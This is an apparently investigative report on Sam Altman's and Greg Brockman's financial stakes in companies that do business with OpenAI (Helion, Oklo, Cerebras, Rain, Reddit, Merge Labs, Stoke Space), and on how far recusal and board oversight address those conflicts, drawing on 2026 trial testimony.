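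Even the June price is complicated by the lead investor's ties to Altman, the largest known shareholder. Thrive, which led the round, is a major investor in OpenAI, and Business Today described it as closely associated with Altman. A lead investor normally does most to set the price, though Thrive was risking its own clients' money, as were Lux Capital, Lightspeed and the other firms that joined it.

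Helion added $35 million to the round in September (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*). In October the US government announced plans to invest $175 million in the company, according to *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish article that cites the *Financial Times*. The money would come from the Commerce Department under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American semiconductor production, and would support work on the high-voltage semiconductors that fusion machines need.

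### What Altman's recusal covered

Altman testified that he did not sign the 2024 agreement and was "recused from it on both sides", meaning at OpenAI and at Helion. He said that OpenAI had never bought or received power from Helion. He said he knew that the companies had made a second agreement in March 2026 but was not familiar with its details. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he responded to the broader attack on his honesty by saying he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

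The statement about power is true but resolves little, because Helion has no power to sell. Any gain to Altman from OpenAI's agreements would have come through Helion's valuation.

The claim that Altman recused himself on both sides is more substantial, and its value depends on what he stepped back from. Typically, somebody suggests a deal like this, staff assess it, the two sides negotiate, and somebody with authority approves the result. Altman says he recused himself from "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". That doesn't clearly exclude him from the negotiation, where the parties settle most of the terms.

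When Altman left Helion's board in March 2026, he promised a broader recusal, saying that he would keep his financial interest and recuse himself from any deal negotiations, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board*. Axios' source also said that he had stepped out of the deal discussions. His unfamiliarity with the March agreement is consistent with this broader recusal. It is unclear from the public testimony how much he said to either side before the final decision on the 2024 agreement.

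No one disputes that Altman suggested Helion to OpenAI's board and vouched for it. If the *Journal* is right, he later suggested the $500 million investment too. Both times, OpenAI's staff and directors knew which answer their chief executive wanted before they started evaluating the deal. Recusing himself from the vote can't undo that, because an employee who recommends against the deal is still disappointing the person who runs the company.

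A stricter rule would have barred Altman from proposing any company in which he has a large stake, and left others at OpenAI to look for energy suppliers. But Altman had spent years as Helion's chairman and presumably understood fusion better than almost anyone else at OpenAI. Because OpenAI needs huge amounts of electricity, a board might reasonably want his advice on promising suppliers. It could then ask an outside engineer to check his claims and compare Helion with its rivals, but no such comparison is public.

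Altman's interest in Helion was public knowledge. *Sam Altman is plowing ahead with nuclear fusion* (Mollman, 2023) described the company as primarily backed by him, and his chairmanship was well known. The directors could therefore discount his enthusiasm, even if they did not know the exact size of his stake.

Altman wanted OpenAI to invest $500 million in Helion, but staff had doubts and the company declined. That refusal is the best evidence that OpenAI's safeguards worked. But OpenAI did grant Helion a second power agreement, which helped Helion raise money elsewhere, and Altman's stake then rose by about $3 billion on paper. Some of that rise would surely have happened without the agreement, because Helion had made technical progress and investors were keen on companies that might power data centres.

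Until March 2026, Altman also had conflicting duties to Helion and OpenAI. As Helion's chairman, he had a duty to help it find customers on good terms, while as OpenAI's chief executive he had a duty to find reliable power at a low price. By his own account, he spent much of his time securing energy and computing power. Doing both jobs while the two companies were bargaining would have been hard even for someone who owned no Helion stock. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board* reported that he left the board to avoid conflicts of interest. His departure ended the conflict between his two duties but did not change his financial interest in Helion.

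### What would raise Helion's value

Altman's stake in Helion gives him a reason to want a large AI buildout, but less reason to want a very fast one. Helion can't supply much electricity before the 2030s, so if AI companies build very fast over the next two years, they will have to rely on gas turbines, existing nuclear plants, solar panels and batteries. Some of the new capacity would still be supplying power when Helion's plants are ready, and would compete with them.

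Helion benefits most when investors believe that AI's demand for electricity will keep growing for a decade or more and that ordinary sources won't be enough. Faster progress in AI probably strengthens that belief. A long pause in AI development would weaken it, as would a discovery that made AI models need far less electricity. Altman's interest therefore lies more in how large the industry eventually becomes than in whether OpenAI releases its next model a few months sooner or later.

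The value of Altman's investment in Helion depends more on whether the company's fusion machine works than on demand for electricity. Demand cannot save the investment if the machine never produces net electricity, and if it produces cheap electricity, factories and homes will also want it. Kirtley told Blum that Altman usually asks him, "How do we move faster?" The question is about Helion's progress on fusion, and any large shareholder in a start-up running behind schedule would ask roughly the same thing.

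### Oklo

Altman also became chairman of Oklo, which is developing small fission reactors, in 2015, the same year he became chairman of Helion. Fission is proven technology, so Oklo doesn't face Helion's basic scientific uncertainty, but it must still satisfy regulators and build reactors at a price customers will pay. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected Oklo's first application for a plant in January 2022 because the company had not provided enough information. Oklo's current design would produce 75 megawatts, and the company aims to start its first commercial plant, at Idaho National Laboratory, in 2028.

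Oklo went public by merging with AltC, a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC) that Altman had founded and led. A SPAC raises money from the public and then looks for a private business to merge with. AltC and Oklo announced their merger in July 2023, valuing Oklo at $850 million, and completed it in May 2024. Oklo received about $306 million.

Altman was on both sides of Oklo's merger with a SPAC. He chaired Oklo and led the SPAC, and his investment firm, Hydrazine, had been one of Oklo's early backers. SPAC founders also have a conflict of interest because they usually get about a fifth of the shares for almost nothing, and those shares become worthless if the SPAC doesn't complete a merger in time.

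Suppose a SPAC sells 10 million shares to the public at $10 each and its founders get another 2.5 million for almost nothing. If the shares fall to $5 after the merger, the public investors have lost $50 million, while the founders hold stock worth $12.5 million. Founders can therefore profit from a merger that loses money for public investors. The usual protections are that the SPAC must disclose such conflicts and that public shareholders can take their money back instead of joining the merger. Some SPACs also withhold part of the founders' shares until the price rises. Oklo's shares fell 54% on their first day of trading under its own name.

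The merger shows that Altman was willing to be on both sides of a large transaction when the rules allowed it and the other investors knew. OpenAI was not a party, so the deal raises no question about his loyalty to OpenAI.

Altman stepped down as Oklo's chairman in April 2025. The *Financial Times* reported that he did so to avoid a conflict of interest ahead of talks about Oklo supplying energy to OpenAI. His departure also made it easier for Oklo to sell to OpenAI's competitors, who might not want to share their expansion plans with a supplier chaired by OpenAI's chief executive. Meta has since agreed to buy power from Oklo.

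Oklo and OpenAI do not appear to have reached an agreement afterward. The list of Altman's holdings in the Oakland court case covered companies that had done business with OpenAI, and Oklo is not on it. Its absence is consistent with there being no deal by the spring of 2026, but it also means the list gives no value for any Oklo shares he still had.

Altman's Oklo shares became harder to track after he left the company's board. A listed American company has to publish the holdings of its directors, its top executives and anyone who owns more than 5% of its voting shares. While Altman was chairman, Oklo had to report his shares however few he owned. Now it has to report them only if he owns more than 5%, so he could keep a stake worth many millions of dollars without it appearing in Oklo's annual disclosures.

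The timing of the two departures is hard to reconcile. Altman gave up the chair at Oklo in April 2025, before any supply agreement with OpenAI. At Helion, where his stake was far more valuable to him than his role, he stayed on as chairman through the 2024 agreement and until March 2026. He may have thought that recusal was enough for a small early agreement and that he needed to leave only for a much larger one. If so, his departure from Oklo suggests that he had adopted a stricter standard by then, but he took almost a year to apply it to Helion.

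## Cerebras, Rain and the private holdings of Greg Brockman

Cerebras, a chip designer in Sunnyvale, California, has a working product, and OpenAI has agreed to spend more than $20 billion on it. Helion, by contrast, has never delivered electricity to OpenAI. Altman owns shares in Cerebras, as does Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president. Brockman also owns part of Altman's family office.

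### What Cerebras sells

Chipmakers normally print many chips on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut it up. Cerebras makes a single chip the size of a dinner plate from the whole wafer. The chip has an area of 46,225 square millimetres, according to the company's final prospectus (Cerebras, 2026). The B200, a top chip from the market leader, Nvidia, has an area of about 1,600 square millimetres.

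Cerebras makes its chip so large in order to run AI models faster. A chatbot writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, and at each step the hardware has to fetch much of the model from memory. Most AI systems keep that memory on separate chips and split a large model across many processors, so data constantly travels between chips. Cerebras puts 44 gigabytes of memory on the wafer itself, where data moves far faster, though the largest models still need several wafers. The company claims that for many tasks its systems are up to 15 times faster than the leading systems built on graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip Nvidia sells. That figure is a best case from a company selling shares.

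OpenAI had ordinary commercial reasons to want the Cerebras deal. A lab that depends on one chip supplier has to accept that supplier's prices and wait its turn for deliveries. Gardizy and Pau reported in *OpenAI to Spend More Than $20 Billion on Cerebras Chips* that the deal was meant to lessen OpenAI's dependence on Nvidia and might lower its computing costs. In a joint statement, the two companies gave faster responses as the reason, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). Amazon's cloud business signed up with Cerebras in March 2026 and Microsoft did so later in the year, which suggests that the chips also appeal to companies that Sam Altman does not run.

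### The talks of 2017

OpenAI once considered buying Cerebras. Reuters' *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman* (2026) reports Brockman's testimony that he owned Cerebras shares at various times when OpenAI was discussing a purchase. Altman first invested in Cerebras in 2017, according to Fahrutdinov's *Sam Altman made tens of millions of dollars on OpenAI partner's IPO* (2026). Cerebras did not deliver a system until three years later.

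Glitchwire's *What OpenAI saw in Cerebras* quotes an email from that year in which Brockman argued that exclusive access to Cerebras's hardware would give OpenAI "an overwhelming hardware advantage over Google". OpenAI was then a small nonprofit that could not outspend Google on ordinary chips, so owning a better chip that Google could not buy was one of the few ways it might catch up. Brockman testified that Musk was open to a deal. Glitchwire, a little-known site, attributes the collapse of the talks to Musk's demand for control, but that sounds more like the reason for the founders' wider split than the reason the deal failed.

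If OpenAI had bought Cerebras, Altman and Brockman would have been on both sides of the deal, because they helped run the charity that would be paying and would have received part of the price. Cerebras sold shares at about $16 each in 2018. At that price, the shares the two men held in late 2025 would have been worth about $1.4 million and $1.2 million, assuming they already owned all of them. It is hard to believe that either man wanted to remake OpenAI's strategy for such small sums. But donors, Musk above all, were paying for OpenAI, and his openness to the deal would count as informed consent only if he knew who owned the shares.

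### The purchase agreement

OpenAI and Cerebras eventually struck a deal on Christmas Eve 2025 and announced it three weeks later. Cerebras would provide 750 megawatts of computing capacity in stages through 2028. People familiar with the terms told Bloomberg that the deal was worth more than $10 billion. In April, Gardizy and Pau reported that it was worth more than $20 billion over three years and included an equity stake for OpenAI.

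Musk's lawyer, Molo, still used the $10 billion figure when he questioned Altman on 12 May. The prospectus, dated 13 May, describes the deal announced in January as worth more than $20 billion and gives the same capacity, 750 megawatts. The larger figure is better because it comes from a securities filing.

OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion and received warrants that could give it up to 11% of the company. OpenAI will pay a fraction of a cent per share, according to The Information's *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI*. It receives the shares as it buys computing power, so they work like a discount. Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI can earn a good part of the stake without spending the full $20 billion.

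These warrants count in Altman's favour, because issuing nearly free shares to OpenAI dilutes existing Cerebras shareholders, including Altman and Brockman. Their private interests conflicted with OpenAI's on this term, and OpenAI did very well. The Information estimated that the part of OpenAI's stake likely to vest early was worth $1.8 billion at the public offering price.

The existing shareholders had good reason to accept the dilution. A total of $20 billion over three years would average almost $6.7 billion a year, 13 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue of about $510 million. The contract also helped Cerebras in its second attempt to go public, because it could point to OpenAI and Amazon in the new filing. The first attempt, filed in 2024 and withdrawn the next year, had been derailed by US government scrutiny of the company's relationship with G42, an Emirati firm that was both a key customer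 and an investor.

Altman also appeared in a promotional video for the offering, praising Cerebras's chips for running models quickly. Companies often ask big customers to do this, but Altman personally owned Cerebras shares, and OpenAI held warrants worth far more. Fahrutdinov reported that Cerebras declined to comment to Business Insider on Altman's gains and that OpenAI did not respond.

### What the listing did for Altman and Brockman

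Cerebras listed on 14 May 2026, two days after Molo showed the court an exhibit listing Altman's holdings. News reports have since valued Altman's stake at $3.2 million, $16 million, nearly $28 million and about $30 million. The figures differ because they use share prices from different dates for the same 89,373 shares listed in the exhibit. The exhibit's $3.2 million valuation works out at about $36 a share, the price investors paid in a 2025 funding round.

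The Information puts Brockman's holding at roughly 77,000 shares, and *The AI Trade Keeps on Giving* (Renbarger and Dotan, 2026) puts it at about 78,000. The table uses the lower number.

| Date | Price per share | Altman's shares | Brockman's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | About $36 | $3.2 million | $2.8 million |
| Offer price, 13 May 2026 | $185 | $16.5 million | $14.2 million |
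| First day's close, 14 May | $311 | $27.8 million | $23.9 million |
| 12 November | About $98 | $8.7 million | $7.5 million |
| 1 December | About $125 | $11.2 million | $9.7 million |

Cerebras shares were 47.2% below their offer price in November, according to Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge as profit surprise, forecast raise ease AI spending worries* (2026). They closed at $99.56 on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Systems Rises 5.65% Yet Closes Below Daily EMAs* (2026). Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026) reported that they jumped about 26% the next day. They rose because of an agreement under which the two companies' chips will share the work of running AI agents (NVIDIA, 2026). The agreement makes Cerebras a partner of Nvidia, though Cerebras was supposed to help OpenAI depend less on Nvidia.

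The values assume that both men kept their shares, though holders this small could have sold without announcing it.

At the offer price, Altman's stake was worth about five times its value at the end of 2025, a gain of $13 million. That was about a third of one percent of his wealth, which Forbes put at $4 billion. Even at the first day's high of $385 a share, his entire Cerebras stake was worth $34 million, under 1% of his fortune. His paper gain on Helion that year was more than 200 times the $13 million.

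Altman's stake in Cerebras is also too small to give him much reason to favour it in a negotiation. The Information reported that the offer price valued the company at $56 billion, including all options and warrants. That implies about 300 million shares, of which Altman owns around 0.03%. If OpenAI overpaid Cerebras by $1 billion, his part of the extra profit would be about $300,000 before tax. His shares might gain more than that if investors expected the overpayments to continue. If OpenAI overpaid Helion by the same amount, his part of the extra profit would be roughly $300 million.

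Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, blamed delays in delivering OpenAI's computing capacity on industry-wide shortages of land and power. Power shortages hurt Cerebras but make Helion's planned source of electricity more valuable. The same news can therefore move the value of Altman's stake in Cerebras and his much larger stake in Helion in opposite directions.

A stake this small can still matter legally. The federal rule on related-party transactions probably wouldn't cover it, because it is far below ten percent of Cerebras. But directors and officers also owe their company a duty of loyalty, which has no fixed threshold. Courts generally ask whether an interest was large enough to sway the person who held it, which would help Altman on Cerebras. They also ask whether the person told the board, and a board can't judge a 0.03% stake harmless if it doesn't know about it.

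Molo also had a tactical reason to bring up the stake. He was trying to show that Altman was dishonest, and an interest that Altman had failed to mention would help with that at almost any size.

### Rain

Altman's investment in a much smaller chip company went badly. Rain AI, founded in 2017, was developing neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of the brain. Its patents concerned ways of doing calculations close to a chip's memory, which saves time and energy by moving data less. Altman personally invested more than $1 million in the company and took part in its first funding round in 2018. In 2019, the year he became OpenAI's chief executive, OpenAI signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of Rain's chips once they were available.

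The letter was not binding, but Rain could still use it to attract investors. The Decoder's *OpenAI to buy neuromorphic AI chips for $51 million* describes documents, obtained by WIRED, for a $33 million funding round in April 2022. The documents cited both Altman's personal investment and OpenAI's letter as reasons to back the company. An investor could easily have read these as two independent endorsements. Altman had an interest in both, though OpenAI's engineers may well have formed their own view of Rain's technology.

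OpenAI never bought the chips. The purchase depended on a successful pilot, a person with knowledge of the agreement told The Information. Rain later failed to find a buyer, and almost all its employees left. OpenAI considered buying the company but bought only some of its patents. When a start-up fails, its creditors usually get paid before its shareholders, so Altman may have recovered little or nothing.

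OpenAI set a condition for paying Rain and didn't pay when the condition wasn't met, which is evidence against the view that OpenAI reliably rescues Altman's investments. If Altman's double role harmed anyone, it was Rain's 2022 investors, who may have relied too heavily on a letter that did not bind OpenAI.

Rain is also missing from the nine-company list in the Oakland case, even though OpenAI signed the letter and bought the patents. Whoever compiled the list may not have counted either as doing business, or Altman may no longer have had shares to report. The second explanation is somewhat less likely because the list includes Reddit, and he had sold his Reddit shares. The list may not cover every company that Altman has invested in and OpenAI has dealt with.

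### Brockman's fortune

Brockman's finances are very different from Altman's. He testified on 4 May 2026 that his direct equity in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, which is about 3.5% of the company at its $852 billion valuation. He had invested none of his own money. Few people outside the company probably knew the figure before he testified.

Molo confronted Brockman with a 2017 journal entry in which he had asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Molo then asked why Brockman had not given the other $29 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). According to Quartz, Molo asked whether such a large stake breached Brockman's duty to humanity, and Brockman said no, adding that OpenAI had "created the most well-resourced nonprofit in history". OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake at about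 $200 billion that day.

The journal entry shows that Brockman thought about getting rich, but people can want a billion dollars and also want AI to go well. The entry is better evidence of whether money was on his mind in 2017, when the founders were deciding whether OpenAI should have a for-profit arm.

Brockman's outside holdings overlap a good deal with OpenAI's business partners. He testified to investments in Cerebras, Helion and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips in data centres. *OpenAI's president does “all the things,” except answer a question*, a summary of The Verge's report from the trial, also lists Stripe among his investments. His Stripe stake is reportedly worth $471 million, which would make it worth much more than his Cerebras shares. The stake has an innocent origin, since he was Stripe's chief technology officer before he helped found OpenAI.

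Sherwood News' *OpenAI's president Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* reported that Molo asked Brockman whether, as OpenAI's president, he had been involved in its decisions to do business with Cerebras and CoreWeave. When OpenAI and Cerebras announced their deal in January, Brockman promoted it publicly, saying it would help speed up ChatGPT.

Brockman's OpenAI shares, unlike Altman's arrangement, give him a financial reason not to favor his outside investments at the company's expense. If OpenAI overpaid Cerebras by $1 billion, his 3.5% of OpenAI would bear about $35 million of the cost, while his 77,000 Cerebras shares would gain around $250,000.

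The same $30 billion stake gives Brockman a much stronger financial reason than Altman to want OpenAI to grow quickly. If a pause in AI development cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, he would lose $3 billion, more than six times the reported value of his stake in Stripe. His direct equity in OpenAI therefore matters far more than his outside holdings to anyone judging what he says about the pace of AI.

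### The share in Altman's family office

In 2017 Altman gave Brockman a stake, then worth $10 million, in Altman's family office. OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit and had no shares to offer. Askhoma's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*, which reproduces WIRED's trial report, describes the family office stake as Brockman's initial pay at OpenAI.

The summary of The Verge's report puts the share at 1%. If a 1% share was worth $10 million in 2017, the whole family office was worth $1 billion. That seems high, given that estimates of Altman's entire net worth in 2024 were between $1 billion and $2 billion. The 1% may be a more recent figure, or the office may also have been managing other people's money. The $10 million figure is better sourced than the 1%.

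Musk, who was then on OpenAI's board and was its main donor, learned of the gift from Jared Birchall, who runs his family office. Altman had mentioned it to Birchall during a conversation about something else. Birchall told Musk in an email that Altman had "compensated Greg on the side" and that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman with two question marks. Brockman testified that Musk did not know about the arrangement at first, and that he and Altman disclosed it in 2017 when Musk asked. The two accounts are consistent if Musk asked by forwarding the email.

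In court, Molo asked Brockman whether he was loyal to Altman. "I don't know I would say it quite like that," Brockman answered, according to Reuters.

A sympathetic view of the gift is that OpenAI was competing for staff with Google, which could pay them in valuable shares, and Altman used his own money to keep a colleague the charity could not afford. The gift cost OpenAI's donors nothing, and Altman did not keep it secret from Musk's side for long, since he told Birchall about it himself.

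Birchall worked for Musk, but his worry was reasonable. Someone who receives money from a colleague may feel that they owe the colleague something, as well as their employer. In 2017 the founders were arguing about which of them should control OpenAI, and Brockman's support mattered a great deal. He had just received $10 million from one of the two main contenders, and its future value depended on how well that contender invested.

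Owning part of Altman's family office gives Brockman a reason to care about Altman's investments in general, including ones he has never heard of, whereas owning shares in a supplier like Cerebras gives him a reason to favour that one company. The family office stake could also make him slower to object if Altman used his position at OpenAI to help one of his investments, and harder to persuade that Altman should leave OpenAI, if his departure would damage the portfolio.

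In November 2023, OpenAI's other directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as the board's chairman. Brockman resigned the same day, and both men returned within a week. Musk's lawyers argued that financial ties may have compromised Brockman's independence. But Brockman had been Altman's close colleague for eight years by then, and he had a large stake in a company that might have collapsed without Altman. Either fact would explain his resignation without the family office.

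The gift is probably also a much weaker financial incentive for Brockman now than in 2017, when it may have been the most valuable thing he had received for working at OpenAI. If his share is 1%, he gains $10 million for every $1 billion the family office gains, or about 0.03% of the value of his OpenAI shares.

Brockman's holdings matter now because he is an obvious person to take over decisions from which Altman recuses himself. AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* calls him Altman's top lieutenant. If a decision concerned Helion, Brockman would also have a financial interest in it, since he owns Helion shares directly and may own more through the family office. Everyone below him at OpenAI ultimately reports to him or Altman, so Altman's recusal would do little unless Brockman also stepped back and the outside directors made the decision.

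## Reddit, Merge Labs and other Altman companies that deal with OpenAI

OpenAI has bought text for its chatbot and payment processing for its subscriptions from companies in which Altman owned shares worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It has also invested in a start-up that he co-founded.

The table sorts six of Altman's companies by what OpenAI did with each. The last column covers only OpenAI's part, because someone with a large stake in a company may still gain very little from a particular contract.

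| Company | What OpenAI did | Altman's interest | His likely gain from OpenAI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Bought data and advertising, sold AI services | Over $600 million at the March 2024 listing, since sold | Large |
| Stripe | Bought payment services | $633 million | Small |
| Retro Biosciences | Formed a research partnership | $258 million | Unknown |
| Merge Labs | Invested | Co-founder and director, reportedly without shares | Unknown, perhaps no money at all |
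| Stoke Space | Discussed investing, with no deal reported | Family office stake of unknown size | None so far |
| Tools for Humanity | No known agreement | Co-founder, with a stake of unknown size | None known |

OpenAI has also bought some of the companies on the Oakland list, according to iwirednews' *Memes on his phone! Sam Altmans trial testimony takes a turn* (2026), a repost of a trial report. An acquisition can turn private shares into cash at once, but Reuters reported no value for any of the companies OpenAI bought.

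### Reddit

Altman's ties to Reddit, the online forum site, predate OpenAI. He was briefly its interim chief executive in 2014. He was also an early investor, and announced that he and the others in his funding round would give 10% of their shares from the round to Reddit's users, according to RetailWire. He quietly left the board in 2022, as OpenAI was becoming prominent and Reddit was preparing to go public, according to The Verge's *Sam Altman owns a big chunk of Reddit*.

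Reddit's February 2024 S-1 listed Altman as the company's third-largest shareholder, with 8.7%. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, had 3.3%. Fortune (2024) put Altman's holding at 789,456 ordinary shares and 11.4 million shares with extra votes. Huffman and other Reddit executives planned to sell some of their stock in the March listing, but Altman sold none. He still had his whole stake when OpenAI and Reddit announced their deal less than two months later.

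The agreement of 16 May 2024 gave OpenAI access to Reddit's Data API, which lets software collect posts in bulk as people write them. OpenAI (2024) said it would use the posts in ChatGPT and new products. Reddit would use OpenAI's models to build features for its users, and OpenAI would advertise on Reddit. Neither company disclosed the price. Molo called it a $200 million deal when questioning Altman in court two years later.

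OpenAI's $200 million price doesn't look high next to Google's licensing agreement with Reddit, signed in February 2024 for a reported $60 million a year, according to Entrepreneur. At that rate, $200 million would pay for a little over three years. But outsiders can't compare the two agreements properly, because OpenAI's also included advertising and AI services and they don't know how long it runs.

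Even if Reddit had no costs in earning the $200 million, Altman's share would have been about $17 million. He gained much more from the rise in Reddit's share price. The shares closed at $56.38 on the day of the announcement, Fortune reported, which made his 12.2 million shares worth about $687 million. They then rose 11% in after-hours trading, according to TechSpot, adding roughly $75 million to his stake. After-hours prices can be erratic, so this is only a rough measure of what the deal was worth to him. Investors may also have been reacting to the news that a second big AI company would pay for Reddit's data, which could matter more to Reddit's future than one contract.

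### Who negotiated with Reddit

When OpenAI announced its partnership with Reddit, it disclosed that Altman was a Reddit shareholder. It said its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had led the partnership and its independent board had approved it. Most readers would have concluded that Altman stayed out of the talks.

Altman took part in the negotiations. Molo told the court that Altman had an "obvious conflict" in spearheading them. Altman answered that the board was to approve any final terms and that he had "other people in the room" with him, and he called the arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". According to GeekWire, he also testified that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to participate because he had the most context.

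Reddit presumably made the threat. Until it changed its terms in 2023, companies could collect large amounts of its data cheaply or for free. Reddit's draft registration statement gives the new price for heavy users as generally $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Reddit has since sued Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, for allegedly using its data without permission (Warfield, *Reddit soars after suing Anthropic*).

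If OpenAI faced a similar claim, it may have been paying partly to avoid a lawsuit over data it had already used. That would make the price harder to judge, since Google's contract would no longer be a fair comparison. It would also make Altman's position more awkward, because he was representing OpenAI against Reddit while owning 8.7% of Reddit. Each extra $10 million OpenAI agreed to pay would have been worth up to $870,000 to him.

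Altman's best defence is that the board knew about his stake, asked for his help anyway and kept the final decision, as a board is entitled to do. His knowledge of Reddit could have helped OpenAI settle quickly, and $870,000 was not much to someone with more than $600 million in Reddit stock. He stood to gain much more from a deal happening at all, because it might raise Reddit's share price. But OpenAI also had good reasons to want a deal, so his interests and OpenAI's mostly aligned on that point.

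The defence has two weaknesses. Much of Altman's context must have come from his years as a Reddit investor and board member, which also gave him a conflict of interest. And directors who approve final terms see only the agreement the negotiators bring them. They can compare it with Google's, but they can't know whether someone with no Reddit shares would have got a lower price.

Altman's use of the word "recusal" is also hard to accept here. His actions are compatible with the narrow definition he gave in his Helion testimony, but most people would expect a recused executive to be absent from the negotiation.

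OpenAI's announcement may have been literally true, because Lightcap could have led the talks while Altman joined them. But it left out Altman's participation, which a reader worried about the conflict would most have wanted to know about.

OpenAI was a private company, so it did not have to follow the SEC's rule on related-party transactions. The rule probably would not have covered a stake of 8.7% anyway. OpenAI therefore voluntarily disclosed more than the rule requires of listed companies.

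By October 2024 Altman's stake was worth more than $1 billion, according to a headline on Fortune's *Reddit* page. The Oakland exhibit showed that he had sold it by the end of 2025. The exact dates, the prices and his reasons are not public, so it is unclear whether he sold to end the conflict or because he thought it was a good time to sell. He no longer gains if OpenAI pays Reddit more, but he keeps any gain from the 2024 deal that was still in the share price when he sold.

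### Merge Labs

Merge Labs is developing brain-computer interfaces, devices that let people control a machine with signals from the brain. It was set up to rival Musk's Neuralink, which implants electrodes surgically. Merge hopes to avoid invasive surgery by using ultrasound (Gülen, 2026, *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round*).

OpenAI refused to invest in Helion, but on 15 January 2026 it announced that it was joining Merge's seed round. The round raised $252 million in total, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). Gülen reported that the round valued Merge at $850 million and that OpenAI invested more than anyone else.

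The amount OpenAI paid remains unknown, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*. All the investors in the round together bought about 30% of Merge if the $850 million valuation includes the new money, or about 23% if it doesn't. OpenAI's share is smaller than the total in either case.

OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) makes a business case for the investment, arguing that technology becomes more useful whenever people can express what they want more directly, and that brain interfaces will need AI to interpret weak and noisy signals. The two companies will also work together on AI models for science. The investment is reasonable as a long-term bet, but it is far from OpenAI's existing business, and a board could easily have turned it down if a stranger had proposed it.

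Bellan's *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman’s Brain Computer Interface Startup Merge Labs* treats the investment as an extreme example of the circular deals common in AI. OpenAI invests in its chief executive's start-up, the start-up uses OpenAI's technology, and if the product works, people have another way to use OpenAI's models.

In its announcement, OpenAI listed Altman as one of Merge's co-founders "in a personal capacity". It did not say who proposed, negotiated or approved the investment. When it announced the Reddit deal twenty months earlier, it named a lead executive and mentioned the board's approval. Independent directors may well have approved the Merge investment too, but outsiders can't tell from the announcement.

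Altman helped to found Merge "in a personal capacity", which presumably means for himself and not as OpenAI's representative. His separate role at the company receiving OpenAI's investment makes the conflict clearer. AI News reported that a spokesperson told TechCrunch that Merge's co-founders also sit on its board, so Altman has duties to both sides of the investment, as he did when he chaired Helion.

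Altman may have no financial interest in Merge, however. According to Business Today, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2026 that he sits on Merge's board but holds no equity in it. If he also has no other stake, such as shares held through his family office or promised to him, a high valuation for Merge would not make him richer. This arrangement would pose much less of a conflict of interest than the one he proposed for Helion.

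Altman could still want Merge to succeed for non-financial reasons. He wrote about a merger of humans and machines in a 2017 blog post, years before the company existed, and he has been open about his rivalry with Musk. An executive who spends his employer's money on a project he has cared about for years may judge it too favorably even if he earns nothing from it, and a rule that covers only shareholdings would not address that bias.

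Bloomberg linked Merge to a belief among Silicon Valley investors that AI will grow so advanced that people feel compelled to augment their brains. Predictions of very powerful AI, including frightening ones, could therefore make Merge easier to fund.

### Stoke Space

Altman's talks with Stoke Space, a rocket company in Kent, Washington, began in the summer of 2025 and gained momentum that autumn. Stoke is developing a fully reusable rocket, Nova. The idea was to put data centres in orbit, where they could run on solar power without using land or the electricity grid. One proposal was for OpenAI to make a series of investments, worth billions of dollars, that could have given it control of Stoke, according to Fox Business' *Sam Altman eyes rocket company to take on Elon Musk*. Stoke declined to comment on the *Journal*'s original report.

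The *Journal* reported the following April that Altman's husband had invested in Stoke through Hydrazine, a detail missing from that first account. The size of the holding is not public. If OpenAI had paid billions for shares in Stoke, the deal would also have set a new price for the family's shares.

Wallstreetcn's *As OpenAI Plans IPO, Altman Reported to Push Company Investment* (2026), another summary of the *Journal*'s article, adds that some OpenAI directors did not know about the talks. Lopatto and Field's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* records Altman's general defence of his outside investments from the trial, which is that he recuses himself from related-party transactions and lets the boards of the companies involved decide. But directors can't supervise talks they don't know about.

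Chief executives often hold exploratory conversations, and most never reach the board because they come to nothing. If Altman would have disclosed the family's stake before asking for money, the directors lost little by not knowing sooner. But by the time a proposal involves billions of dollars and control of another company, the person making it has already helped to shape the terms. Altman could easily have mentioned the holding at the start.

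People close to OpenAI said that the talks were no longer active. Wallstreetcn reported that discussions about cooperating on rocket launches had continued into 2026 and that Altman was still interested. Both accounts could be right if the investment talks ended but a more modest arrangement remained possible. In February 2026, Altman called data centres in space "ridiculous" at a conference in New Delhi, which surprised some of the people involved in the negotiations. He may have changed his mind or meant that the idea was ridiculous for now. No deal has been reported, so OpenAI has not raised the value of the Stoke holding through a purchase.

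### Retro Biosciences and Stripe

Altman is known to have invested $180 million in Retro, the anti-ageing company. If he put in nothing more, he had a paper gain of $78 million by the end of 2025.

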